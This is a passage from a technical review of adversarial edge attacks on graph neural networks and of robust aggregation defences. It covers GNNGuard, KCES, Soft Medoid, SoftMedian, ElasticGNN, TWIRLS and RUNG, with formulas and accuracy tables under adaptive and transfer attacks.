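The choice of targets mattered even more. Many earlier studies followed Nettack in choosing 40 target nodes: ten that the network classified with the largest margin over the next class, ten with the smallest margin, and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues used 50: ten each with the most links, the fewest links, the largest margin and the smallest margin, and ten at random. The network classified all of them correctly before the attack. Taking the number of links into account lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 points on average, and by about 15 points on Pubmed.

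Ngo and colleagues conclude that well-connected nodes are much more robust. On Cora, the three strongest attacks flipped 88% of nodes with one link, 61% of those with five and 6% of those with fourteen. But this result depends on allowing the attacker the same number of edge changes however many links a node has. One new edge shifts the mean of a node's neighbours' features less when the node has many links, but an attacker who may add as many edges as the node already has can always move that mean halfway to the new neighbours' features. Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed changes in proportion to a node's number of links, and found that well-connected nodes were no harder to flip than others.

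The benchmark also includes a very simple attack called L1D-RND, which needs neither a substitute network nor gradients. At each step, it decides at random whether to add or remove an edge at the target:

- To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not neighbours and links the target to the one with the most links.
- To remove one, it draws a sample of the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose features, added to those of its own neighbours, have the largest total size.

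Attacking 50 nodes in Cora with one edge each took 0.17 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack. L1D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks on undefended citation networks, but on defended ones it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. It won 26 of 30 comparisons against GRAND.

The ranking of the attacks also changed with the type of network. Nettack was the best attack on the citation networks, but on Squirrel, one of the Wikipedia networks, it flipped only 1.9% of an ordinary graph convolutional network's targets when changing one edge. PR-BCD, which uses gradients but considers only a random subset of possible edges at a time, flipped 69.9%. On the largest network, only three of the seven attacks finished the full evaluation within the 120-hour limit.

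### Two answers about GNNGuard

GNNGuard was the most robust defence in the benchmark on citation networks. The table gives the percentage of targets in Cora that each attack flipped by changing one edge. GCN is the undefended graph convolutional network. FGA and PGD rely on gradients, SGA searches only the part of the graph around the target, and GOttack chooses edges by their position in the graph's structure.

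| Attack | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 15.5 | 6.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 33.5 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 | 31.7 | 6.9 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 32.8 | 8.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 29.3 | 9.6 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 33.3 | 10.3 |

Attacks with five edges still had an average success rate of only 17.6% against GNNGuard on the three citation networks. But when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked GNNGuard adaptively, they did not name it among the defences that kept an advantage over the undefended network.

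In the table, the published attacks flipped about twice as many targets as L1D-RND did against the undefended network. Against GNNGuard, they did little better than L1D-RND, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Ngo and colleagues take this as evidence that GNNGuard is robust. But the same result would also occur if the attacks, which were optimised for a different network, chose edges that GNNGuard ignores. In that case, there might be better edges that these attacks would not find.

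Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on some defended models and report only marginal differences from the transferred version. This comparison made up 1,500 of their 98,960 attack experiments. It is weak evidence that adaptive attacks add little, because running a standard attack directly on a defended model is often not enough. Mujkanovic and colleagues, for example, had to change GNNGuard's filter during the search to get useful gradients. Ngo and colleagues state that attacks designed for a particular defence were outside their study's scope.

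The benchmark estimates how often a defence fails against an attacker who does not know it is there, while the adaptive study estimates the most damage a fully informed attacker can do. The studies also differ in targets, budgets and scoring, so the attacker's knowledge alone does not explain the gap between their results for GNNGuard.

The adaptive test is the relevant one for judging whether a defence is robust. A real attacker may not have the victim's weights, but can read how a published defence works, and some defences can be evaded with that knowledge alone. An attacker can evade Jaccard-GCN by knowing only its rule and the words in each paper. GNNGuard is harder to evade because it compares features inside the network, which an attacker without the weights would have to estimate with a substitute model.

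### The graph-free baseline as a minimum

Every test of a defence against edge attacks should include a graph-free baseline, a perceptron trained on the same nodes and features. If the defence is less accurate than this baseline under attack, it would be better to ignore the edges.

Mujkanovic and colleagues built this comparison into their score for global attacks. Let $c(b)$ be a model's accuracy when the attacker has budget $b$, and let $a_{\text{MLP}}$ be the perceptron's accuracy. The score is

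$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the model's accuracy drops to the perceptron's. They rescale it so that the perceptron scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%. A model gets no credit for accuracy that its user could have had without the graph, and there is no need to choose a maximum budget arbitrarily.

The benchmark shows what can go wrong without this comparison. On Chameleon, the other Wikipedia network, every attack on GNNGuard had a success rate of zero because GNNGuard had deleted every edge in the graph. Linked pages there tend to be dissimilar, so the filter flagged every link as suspicious, and no edge attack could affect what remained.

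The success rate counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not penalise a model for being inaccurate from the start. A perceptron, which ignores edges, would score zero under any attack that changes edges after training. Ngo and colleagues treat low success rates on the Wikipedia networks as a sign of effective defence in their main discussion, but as a sign that defences break down in an appendix. Reporting the model's accuracy next to a perceptron's would show which interpretation is right.

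Beating the perceptron is only a minimum requirement, since an undefended network may beat it too at small attack budgets. The perceptron is also the wrong baseline when the attacker changes features. For that case, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges and does not use features.

### A defence from 2026

Newer defences still rely on transfer tests. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, proposed a filter called KCES that does not compare the two ends of an edge directly. It measures how much each edge affects the quantity

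$$\mathrm{GKC}=\frac{2}{N}\,\hat y^\top H^{-1}\hat y,\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}\,(\pi-\arccos s_{ij})}{2\pi}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of nodes $i$ and $j$ after aggregation. The vector $\hat y$ lists each node's cluster number, assigned by a clustering algorithm. GKC tends to be large when nodes with similar aggregated features belong to different clusters. KCES recalculates GKC without each edge in turn, scores the edge by the size of the change, and deletes the edges with the highest scores. It deletes between 10% and 90% of the edges, using the share that works best on a set of validation nodes.

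Jia and colleagues connect GKC to an upper bound on a graph network's error. However, deleting an edge adds the square root of its score to their bound for the remaining graph, so the bound doesn't justify deleting high-scoring edges in particular. The support for deleting them comes from experiments, in which Metattack produced more high-scoring edges, and deleting those edges restored more accuracy than deleting edges at random.

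An adaptive attacker could try to avoid this pattern by adding only edges with low scores, since the scores can be calculated from the graph, the features and the clustering alone. Such edges might do less damage, but the main experiments do not test this. They use existing attacks such as Metattack, Nettack and PR-BCD, none of which was designed to evade KCES. Against these attacks, KCES gives impressive results. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora, a graph convolutional network reached 53.1% accuracy without KCES and 83.0% with it, close to the 84.0% that KCES reached on the clean graph.

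The main comparison also lacks a graph-free baseline, such as a perceptron, which would be especially useful for Flickr, the largest graph tested. The undefended network was 56.2% accurate on the original Flickr graph and 62.8% accurate after random changes to a quarter of the edges, so many of the original edges probably reduced accuracy. KCES reached about 76% both on the original graph and under Metattack. A perceptron's accuracy would also stay the same under attack because it ignores edges, so without its accuracy on Flickr, it is unclear whether the edges KCES keeps are useful.

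## Replacing the mean with the median when combining neighbours

Jaccard-GCN and KCES delete suspicious edges before training. Some other defences keep every edge and replace the weighted mean in the aggregation step with a rule from robust statistics, so that a few false neighbours cannot change the result much.

### Location estimators and the breakdown point

A location estimator summarises a set of points by one central point, such as the mean or the median. Suppose a node has five honest neighbours, each with a single feature, and the values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mean and the median are both 2. An attacker then links the node to other nodes whose feature is 100.

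| False neighbours at 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 45.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 51 | 52 |

If the false neighbours were at a million instead of 100, the mean would be far larger, but the first five medians would stay the same, because the median depends on how many points lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted points that can move it arbitrarily far. A single corrupted point can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is close to zero in a large set. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, which is the highest possible for an estimator that shifts along with the data, because once half the points are corrupted, there is no way to tell from the data which half is clean.

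Each of the first four false neighbours in the table moves the median by another 0.5, and this estimation bias may change a prediction long before the median breaks down. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) proposes measuring the largest shift someone can force by changing $m$ of the $n$ points. For the five honest values, changing one point moves the median by at most 1, changing two moves it by at most 2, and changing three can move it any distance.

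The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the points, so more distant points pull it harder, whereas the median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so every point pulls equally hard. With two false neighbours, the median is 3, with three points (4, 100 and 100) pulling it up and three (0, 1 and 2) pulling it down.

### Soft Medoid

Real nodes have many features, so they have no single order from which to pick a middle node. One solution is to take the median of each feature separately. Another is to use the medoid, the point in the set with the smallest total distance to all the others. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) bases its defence on the medoid.

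Training follows gradients through the aggregation step. The exact medoid returns one neighbour's features and ignores the rest, so the gradient reaches only that neighbour, and a tiny change in the weights can switch the choice to a different one. Training is still possible, and Geisler and colleagues did train networks with the exact medoid and the exact median. Their smooth version, Soft Medoid, worked better. It is a weighted mean of all the neighbours:

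$$t=\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\right)}{\sum_q\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\right)}.$$

A neighbour far from most of the others has a large total distance and therefore a small weight. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall. As $T$ approaches zero, the result approaches the exact medoid, and as $T$ grows, it approaches the mean. With the five honest neighbours and two false ones at 100, the results are:

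| Temperature | near 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Medoid | 3 | 2.98 | 2.34 | 4.23 | 24.6 | 30 |

The best result, at $T=10$, is closer to the honest value of 2 than the median is. At this temperature the false neighbours have almost no weight and the honest ones are weighted fairly equally, so the result is close to the honest mean. Geisler and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with distant outliers.

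Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of one half at every finite temperature. To see why, put $h$ honest points at 0 and $k$ false ones at distance $p$. The weight of a false point relative to an honest one is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(h-k)\,p}{T}\right).$$

If most points are genuine, this weight shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows, while the distance grows only linearly, so a very distant false point contributes almost nothing.

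However, this guarantee covers points that are arbitrarily far away, and an attacker who can only add edges has to choose among existing nodes. At $T=100$, moving the two false neighbours in the example from 100 to 50 raises the result from 4.2 to 6.5, because their added weight more than offsets their smaller distance. A high breakdown point does not prevent this, so the choice of temperature matters.

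### What the certified results show

Geisler and colleagues measured how many edges an attacker could add or delete without changing a correct prediction. Their certificates apply to a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the graph, not to a single run of the network. The table gives averages over correctly classified papers in Cora-ML. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy without voting.

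| Network | Edges added | Edges deleted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| With diffusion | 0.25 | 5.25 | 83.5% |
| Diffusion and exact medoid | 0.73 | 6.28 | 72.4% |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3% |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 0.79 | 5.98 | 79.5% |
| Diffusion and Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |

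The most robust version more than triples the average number of added edges it is certified to withstand, though that average is still below one. Its clean accuracy is about five points lower.

Diffusion adds weighted links between nodes several steps apart, which helps because a robust estimator needs enough points. A node with one citation has only two points, counting itself, so adding two false citations makes half the points false. Diffusion did not improve robustness to added edges when the network still used the mean. The paper's results table has only one version of Soft Medoid without diffusion, and its temperature of 50 makes it almost a mean, so it scored the same as the ordinary network. The certified gains are therefore attributable to diffusion and Soft Medoid together. A separate breakdown by degree suggests that Soft Medoid alone helps well-connected nodes.

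Geisler and colleagues also attacked the network itself, but only with transfer attacks. They found that most versions that resisted edge changes better than an ordinary graph network were more vulnerable to feature changes.

### SoftMedian

Soft Medoid compares every pair of neighbours, so its cost grows with the square of their number. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced a cheaper rule, SoftMedian, which is the aggregation step in the Soft-Median-GDC defence that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested. It first finds the median $m$ of each feature separately, then weights each neighbour by its distance from $m$:

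$$s_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-m\|}{T\sqrt D}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of features. In the example with two false neighbours, $m$ is 3, and SoftMedian gives 2.78 at $T=1$. The false neighbours have practically no weight of their own, but they still cause bias because they have moved $m$ from 2 to 3.

SoftMedian also has a breakdown point of one half, and it can handle very large graphs. In a test on a citation network of 111 million papers, an attacker could change up to a quarter as many links as the target paper had. The attack succeeded against about 90% of targets with an ordinary graph neural network and about 30% with one that used SoftMedian. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* warns that a high breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness, and that the defence could give a false sense of security.

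### ElasticGNN and TWIRLS

Graph convolution smooths features by reducing squared differences across edges, and two further defences change this penalty. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks*, first apply a perceptron to each node's own features to get an output $x_i$. Their network, ElasticGNN, then looks for smoothed outputs $f_i$ that minimise

$$\frac12\sum_i\|f_i-x_i\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2.$$

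The first term keeps each node close to its own perceptron output. The middle term is new, and its norm can be either the Euclidean length of the difference or the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. The last term is the usual squared penalty.

The unsquared penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which makes ordinary gradient descent unsuitable. ElasticGNN therefore stores each edge's pull as a vector. Each step adds a multiple of the current difference between the edge's two nodes to this vector, then shortens the vector to length $\lambda_1$ if it is longer. This limits the pull from the unsquared penalty however much the nodes differ, while the pull from the squared term has no limit.

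Liu and colleagues compared the penalties on graphs in which Metattack had changed 20% of the edges. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the unsquared penalty uses Euclidean length.

| Network | Ordinary graph network | Squared only | Unsquared only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 62.0 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| Political blogs | 51.3 | 65.5 | 68.7 | 77.5 |
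| Pubmed | 77.4 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 86.4 |

On the three citation networks, ElasticGNN with only the squared penalty achieves most or all of the improvement over the ordinary network. That improvement must come from what the ElasticGNN variants share, such as the term that keeps each node near its own perceptron output. The unsquared penalty adds a useful amount on Cora and the political blogs, but little or nothing on the other two citation networks. These tests used Metattack without adapting it to ElasticGNN.

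TWIRLS, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks Inspired by Classical Iterative Algorithms*, proposed, minimises

$$\sum_i\|f_i-x_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho\big(\|f_i-f_j\|^2\big).$$

The function $\rho$ determines the penalty. If $\rho(z^2)=z$, the penalty is the unsquared distance $z$ between the two nodes. TWIRLS handles this by repeating two steps, a method called iteratively reweighted least squares:

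1. Give each edge the weight $d\rho(z^2)/d(z^2)$, which for the unsquared penalty is $1/(2z)$.
2. Take a smoothing step with the ordinary squared penalty, using these weights.

A neighbour at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one at distance 98 gets about 0.005. Under a squared penalty, a neighbour's pull is proportional to its distance, so these weights make every neighbour pull equally hard, as with the median.

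The weight $1/(2z)$ becomes infinite when two nodes have the same features. Yang and colleagues therefore used a truncated $\ell_p$ quasinorm in their experiments, and *Implicit vs Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* (2021), a later paper on TWIRLS, does the same. In the form they list, the penalty is quadratic in distance below a threshold and grows like $z^p$ above it. Neighbours beyond the threshold all pull equally hard when $p=1$, and their pull weakens with distance when $p<1$.

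After Metattack changed 20% of the edges, reweighting raised the accuracy of TWIRLS from 62.9% to 70.2% on Cora and from 63.8% to 70.6% on Citeseer. GNNGuard reached 70.5% on Cora and 65.2% on Citeseer. The attack was again a transfer attack, computed on an ordinary graph network.

### AirGNN for corrupted features

AirGNN is a related design for nodes whose own features are wrong. According to *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022), AirGNN keeps the squared penalty across edges but uses an unsquared penalty on the distance between a node's output and its own features. If those features are corrupted, the output can move far from them with a moderate penalty, and the neighbours then largely determine it.

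The usual test for this defence, also used in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022), gives randomly chosen test nodes random features from a normal distribution. This noise is much easier to resist than a feature attack such as SepAttack, because independent random errors tend to cancel when a network averages over many neighbours. *How Powerful Is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2022) analyses this effect. SepAttack changes every node in the same direction, so its changes do not cancel.

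### Do these defences share one penalty?

Hou and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on single nodes in Cora-ML and Citeseer, changing edges after training. SoftMedian, ElasticGNN and TWIRLS were clearly more robust than the other existing defences they tested. As the attack budget grew, the accuracy of all three fell along similar curves, eventually below that of a perceptron. Hou and colleagues argue that the three behave alike because each approximately minimises unsquared differences across edges.

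The argument is strongest for ElasticGNN and TWIRLS. If ElasticGNN drops its squared term and uses Euclidean length, and TWIRLS uses $\rho(z^2)=z$, the two formulas match when $\lambda=2\lambda_1$, apart from the scaling by degree. Hou and colleagues say that they neglect this scaling, but it can matter. Suppose two linked nodes both have the feature 1, but one has 4 links and the other 100. ElasticGNN penalises the difference between $1/\sqrt4=0.5$ and $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, while the original TWIRLS formula applies no penalty.

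The match also depends on settings that the two papers did not generally use. Hou and colleagues describe $\rho(z^2)=z$ as the default for TWIRLS, but Yang and colleagues avoided it in their experiments, and ElasticGNN usually did best with its squared term included. Even if the formulas were identical, the networks could give different outputs because they use different solvers and stop after a fixed number of steps.

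The link to SoftMedian is looser. The median of each feature exactly minimises the sum of absolute differences from a node's neighbours, but SoftMedian only approximates the median, and at high temperatures it approaches the mean, which minimises the sum of squared differences. SoftMedian also lacks ElasticGNN's term that keeps each node close to its own perceptron output. Without that term, ElasticGNN could reduce its remaining penalty to zero by making all linked nodes equal up to degree scaling, which would make the outputs useless for classification. SoftMedian avoids this because each layer updates every node's features only once, using its neighbours' current features.

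Similar accuracy curves are consistent with a shared penalty but cannot prove it. Accuracy measures only whether predictions are right, so different shifts in the features can produce the same curve. The similarity might also come from other parts the models share, since ElasticGNN and TWIRLS both start from a perceptron output and stay close to it. A better test changes only the penalty, as Liu and colleagues did with ElasticGNN. Their results indicate that the unsquared penalty helps on some graphs, but adding the squared term back did not reduce robustness, although the shared explanation would suggest that it should. An adaptive attack might give a different result.

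### How the unsquared penalty causes bias

Hou and colleagues also use the penalty to explain why all three defences fail at large budgets. Their explanation relies on soft-thresholding, a standard operation for removing noise:

$$S_\lambda(\beta)=\operatorname{sign}(\beta)\max(|\beta|-\lambda,0).$$

It sets values smaller than $\lambda$ to zero and moves every larger value towards zero by $\lambda$. Removing small values is useful because they are often noise, but the large ones also shrink.

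The same operation appears when a node has its own value $x$ and one neighbour fixed at $u$. Leaving out degree scaling, the smoothed value $f$ minimises

$$\tfrac12(f-x)^2+\lambda|f-u|.$$

The solution satisfies $f-u=S_\lambda(x-u)$. If the two values differ by at most $\lambda$, the node takes its neighbour's value exactly. This helps when the neighbour is genuine. In ElasticGNN, 37% of the edges in Cora ended up with almost no difference between their two nodes, compared with 2% under a squared penalty. If the values differ by more than $\lambda$, the node still moves towards its neighbour by $\lambda$.

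With $x=2$, $u=100$ and $\lambda=0.5$, one false neighbour moves the node to 2.5, two move it to 3, and four move it to 4. The results would be the same with the false neighbours at a million. With a squared penalty of the same weight, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(f-u)^2$, a single false neighbour at 100 would move the node to 34.7. The unsquared penalty limits how far each false edge can move the node, but the shifts add up. This calculation leaves out genuine neighbours, which would pull the node back.

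In simulations by Hou and colleagues, an estimator with the unsquared penalty stayed much closer to the honest centre than the mean did, but it moved away as the share of outliers grew. The same bias probably contributes to the falling accuracy of the three defences, though it may not explain all of the fall. Once the attacker can add as many edges as the target already has, about half of the neighbours are false, and even an estimator with the best possible breakdown point can fail. A penalty that stops growing at large distances removes the pull of distant neighbours, but it cannot determine which half is honest.

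### Learned expectiles

*Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (Zhu and Lan, October 2026) proposes a different statistic, the expectile. Like the mean, an expectile minimises squared distances, but it gives points above it a weight of $\tau$ and points below it a weight of $1-\tau$, so it equals the mean when $\tau=0.5$. The paper's network, ExpectileGCN, learns a value of $\tau$ for each layer.

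The expectile can reflect differences in spread that the mean misses, but one distant point can still move it any distance. With $\tau=0.1$, adding two false neighbours at 100 to the five honest values moves the expectile to 6.2, and adding two at 1,000 moves it to 44.5. An attacker does more damage with low values. Two false neighbours at −100 move the expectile to −77.8, compared with −27.1 for the mean.

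Zhu and Lan tested ExpectileGCN by adding random noise to the features, removing random edges within classes and adding random edges between classes. ExpectileGCN had the best average rank of the six methods compared, at 1.88, while a network using the median averaged 3.83. Soft Medoid was not among the six. These results show resistance to random corruption, but Zhu and Lan did not test ExpectileGCN against an optimised attack, which is a harder test. In Zügner and Günnemann's experiments, random edge changes of this kind did far less harm than Metattack.

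## Aggregation that ignores distant neighbours

The unsquared penalty limits the push from each false neighbour, but the pushes add up. Hou and colleagues therefore built RUNG (robust unbiased aggregation), a graph network based on a penalty that stops growing beyond a certain distance.

### The minimax concave penalty

The statistician Cun-Hui Zhang proposed the minimax concave penalty in 2010 for choosing variables in regression. For two linked nodes at distance $y$, it is

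$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}&\text{if }y<\gamma,\\[2mm]\dfrac{\gamma}{2}&\text{if }y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

At short distances the squared term is tiny, so the penalty is close to the plain distance $y$. The penalty flattens as the distance grows and is constant from the threshold $\gamma$ onwards. An edge's pull on a node equals the slope of the penalty, which is $1-y/\gamma$ below the threshold and zero above it. A very large $\gamma$ recovers the unsquared penalty, while a very small one makes the penalty almost the same for every edge whose two nodes differ at all.

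Like ElasticGNN, RUNG starts from each node's perceptron output $x_i$ and looks for smoothed outputs $f_i$, which should make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal H(F)=\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho_\gamma\!\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|\right)+\lambda\sum_i\|f_i-x_i\|^2.$$

The second term keeps each node's output close to its own features. If all of a node's neighbours lie beyond the threshold, only this term affects its output, and the best value of $f_i$ is $x_i$, the perceptron's output.

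### Reweighting the edges

The penalty has a sharp corner at zero and is not convex, so RUNG cannot solve for the minimum directly. Like TWIRLS, it uses iteratively reweighted least squares.

This works because the minimax concave penalty is a concave function of the squared distance $y^2$, so its tangents lie on or above it. If each edge's weight is the slope of the tangent at its current distance, the weighted squared penalty plus a constant is an upper bound on the true penalty, and the two are equal at the current features. Any step that lowers this bound therefore also lowers the true objective.

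The slope of the tangent is $\tfrac12(1/y-1/\gamma)$ below the threshold and zero above it. In the main formula for RUNG, Hou and colleagues leave out the factor of one half and write

$$W_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ \frac1{y_{ij}}-\frac1\gamma\right),$$

while an appendix includes the factor. Doubling all the edge weights has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. The discrepancy does not matter if $\lambda$ is tuned, but a value of $\lambda$ copied from one version would be wrong for the other.

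The table compares these weights, for $\gamma=2$, with the weights $1/y$ that the unsquared penalty gives under the same convention. The pull is the weight times the distance.

| Distance $y$ | Weight in RUNG | Weight $1/y$ | Pull in RUNG | Pull with $1/y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

In RUNG, the neighbour at distance 3 has zero weight, which effectively removes the edge. Unlike Jaccard-GCN, RUNG recomputes the weights in every layer, so an edge with zero weight in one layer can gain weight in a later one if the two nodes move closer together.

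### The quasi-Newton update

Once the weights are fixed, the upper bound is quadratic, and gradient descent could lower it. But the largest safe step size depends on the graph and on the weights, which change in every layer. Exceeding it can make the features diverge, while a step that is too small slows progress. Newton's method needs no step size, but it would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every node.

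Hou and colleagues keep only the diagonal of that matrix, which is trivial to invert. The update for node $i$ is then

$$f_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\,f_j/\sqrt{d_id_j}+\lambda x_i}{\sum_j W_{ij}/d_i+\lambda},$$

where both sums run over the node's neighbours. When all nodes have the same number of links, this is a weighted mean of the neighbours' current features and the node's own perceptron output. Each update forms one layer, and RUNG has ten of them after the perceptron. If every weight is 1, the layer becomes that of APPNP, an existing graph network without a defence, and setting $\lambda=0$ as well leaves the ordinary aggregation step $\hat AF$.

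The convergence theorem guarantees that $\mathcal H$ never rises from one layer to the next. The proof shows that the curvature of the bound is at most twice the diagonal estimate in every direction. The update may therefore overshoot the minimum of the bound, but it never increases the bound's value.

The theorem as printed requires that the weight never decrease with distance, but the proof requires that it never increase. The minimax concave penalty satisfies the proof's condition, so the result still holds for RUNG.

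The objective can have several local minima, and the one the layers approach depends on where they start. The layers can therefore lower the objective without reaching the best solution.

### In what sense the estimate is unbiased

The five honest neighbours from the earlier example, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be summarised by the point with the smallest total penalty. If we set $\gamma=5$ and leave out degree scaling and the node's own features, that point is 2, where the total penalty is 5. Each false neighbour at 100 adds 2.5 to the total penalty at any point among the honest ones.

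| False neighbours at 100 | Cost at 2 | Cost at 100 | Best point | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | tie | 3.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 12.5 | 100 | 4 |

With two false neighbours, the best point stays at 2, while the median moves to 3. With four, the best point jumps to 100, although five of the nine neighbours are honest. The false neighbours can determine the best point without a majority because they all have the same value, while the honest neighbours' values differ.

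The point 2 is still a local minimum, however, so the estimate can still end up there. Starting from 2.5, the reweighting gives 2.39, then 2.27, and continues towards 2, because the false neighbours lie beyond the threshold and have no weight. The global minimum would be a worse estimate here. RUNG starts from each node's own perceptron output, which is sensible if the attacker has changed only edges. An attacker who could also change the node's features might move the starting point close to the false neighbours.

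In statistics, an estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. Zhang's title refers only to "nearly unbiased" variable selection, and Hou and colleagues use the word for an aggregated feature that an attack barely shifts. In their simulated data, the estimate stayed close to the centre of the clean data with 15%, 30% and 45% outliers, but settled at the outliers' centre once outliers were the majority. Hou and colleagues also summed the squared shifts in the aggregated features of all nodes in an attacked graph. This total grew with the attack budget under the unsquared penalty and stayed near zero for RUNG.

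That total can be small even if many predictions change, because small shifts add very little to it once squared. RUNG's accuracy on Cora-ML still fell by almost 20 points at the largest global budget, so the remaining shifts must be enough to change predictions.

The estimate is also far from unbiased when false neighbours are close. If two of them are at 4, no further out than the furthest honest neighbour, the best point moves from 2 to 4, where the objective is 7.0 compared with 8.2 at 2. The median moves only to 3. Reviewers had raised a similar concern about Soft Medoid, and it applies to RUNG as well. According to the conference's published summary of the reviews, the theory of Geisler and colleagues showed that an attacker could hardly push the aggregate to infinity, but robustness requires that small changes to the input do not shift the aggregate significantly.

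### Accuracy under adaptive attack

Hou and colleagues attacked each trained model directly, using a version of PGD for graphs. It assigns each possible edge change a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers by following the gradient, then uses them as probabilities to sample many altered graphs and keeps the most harmful one. The local budget is a percentage of the target node's edge count, and the global budget is a percentage of the whole graph's edge count. Each result is an average over five random data splits.

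The table gives accuracy on Cora-ML in per cent. RUNG-$\ell_1$ is RUNG with the unsquared penalty, and TWIRLS-T is a version of TWIRLS that also cuts off edges beyond a threshold. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns before training.

| Model | No attack | Local 50% | Local 100% | Local 200% | Global 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 82.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
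| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 49.1 |
| GRAND | 84.0 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 51.9 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| GARNET | 82.4 | 61.9 | 42.7 | 9.6 | 58.7 |
| SoftMedian | 80.0 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 | 58.1 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 58.7 |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.0 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 40.7 | 60.8 |
| RUNG-$\ell_1$ | 84.0 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 14.0 | 59.8 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 65.1 |
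| Perceptron | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 65.0 |

The first four columns cover the nodes chosen for local attacks and the last covers all test nodes, which is why the perceptron has two different accuracies. Six other defences in the comparison ended at 5.6% or lower under the largest local attack. ElasticGNN is missing because it was unclear how to attack it adaptively. In the earlier comparison with SoftMedian and TWIRLS, its accuracy was measured on ready-made altered graphs from Mujkanovic and colleagues, so its curve is weaker evidence than theirs.

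The most informative comparison is between RUNG and RUNG-$\ell_1$, which share the perceptron, the layers and the solver. They are equally accurate without an attack, but RUNG is 55 points more accurate at the largest local budget, so the shape of the penalty makes a large difference here. TWIRLS-T is the only other model above 15%, which also suggests that the improvement comes from cutting off distant neighbours.

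The local results vary considerably between splits. At the 200% budget, the spread is ±9.0 points for RUNG, ±11.8 for TWIRLS-T and ±6.4 for the perceptron. RUNG's lead over TWIRLS-T is much larger than these spreads, but the three-point gap between RUNG and the perceptron is smaller. The global results vary by only about one point.

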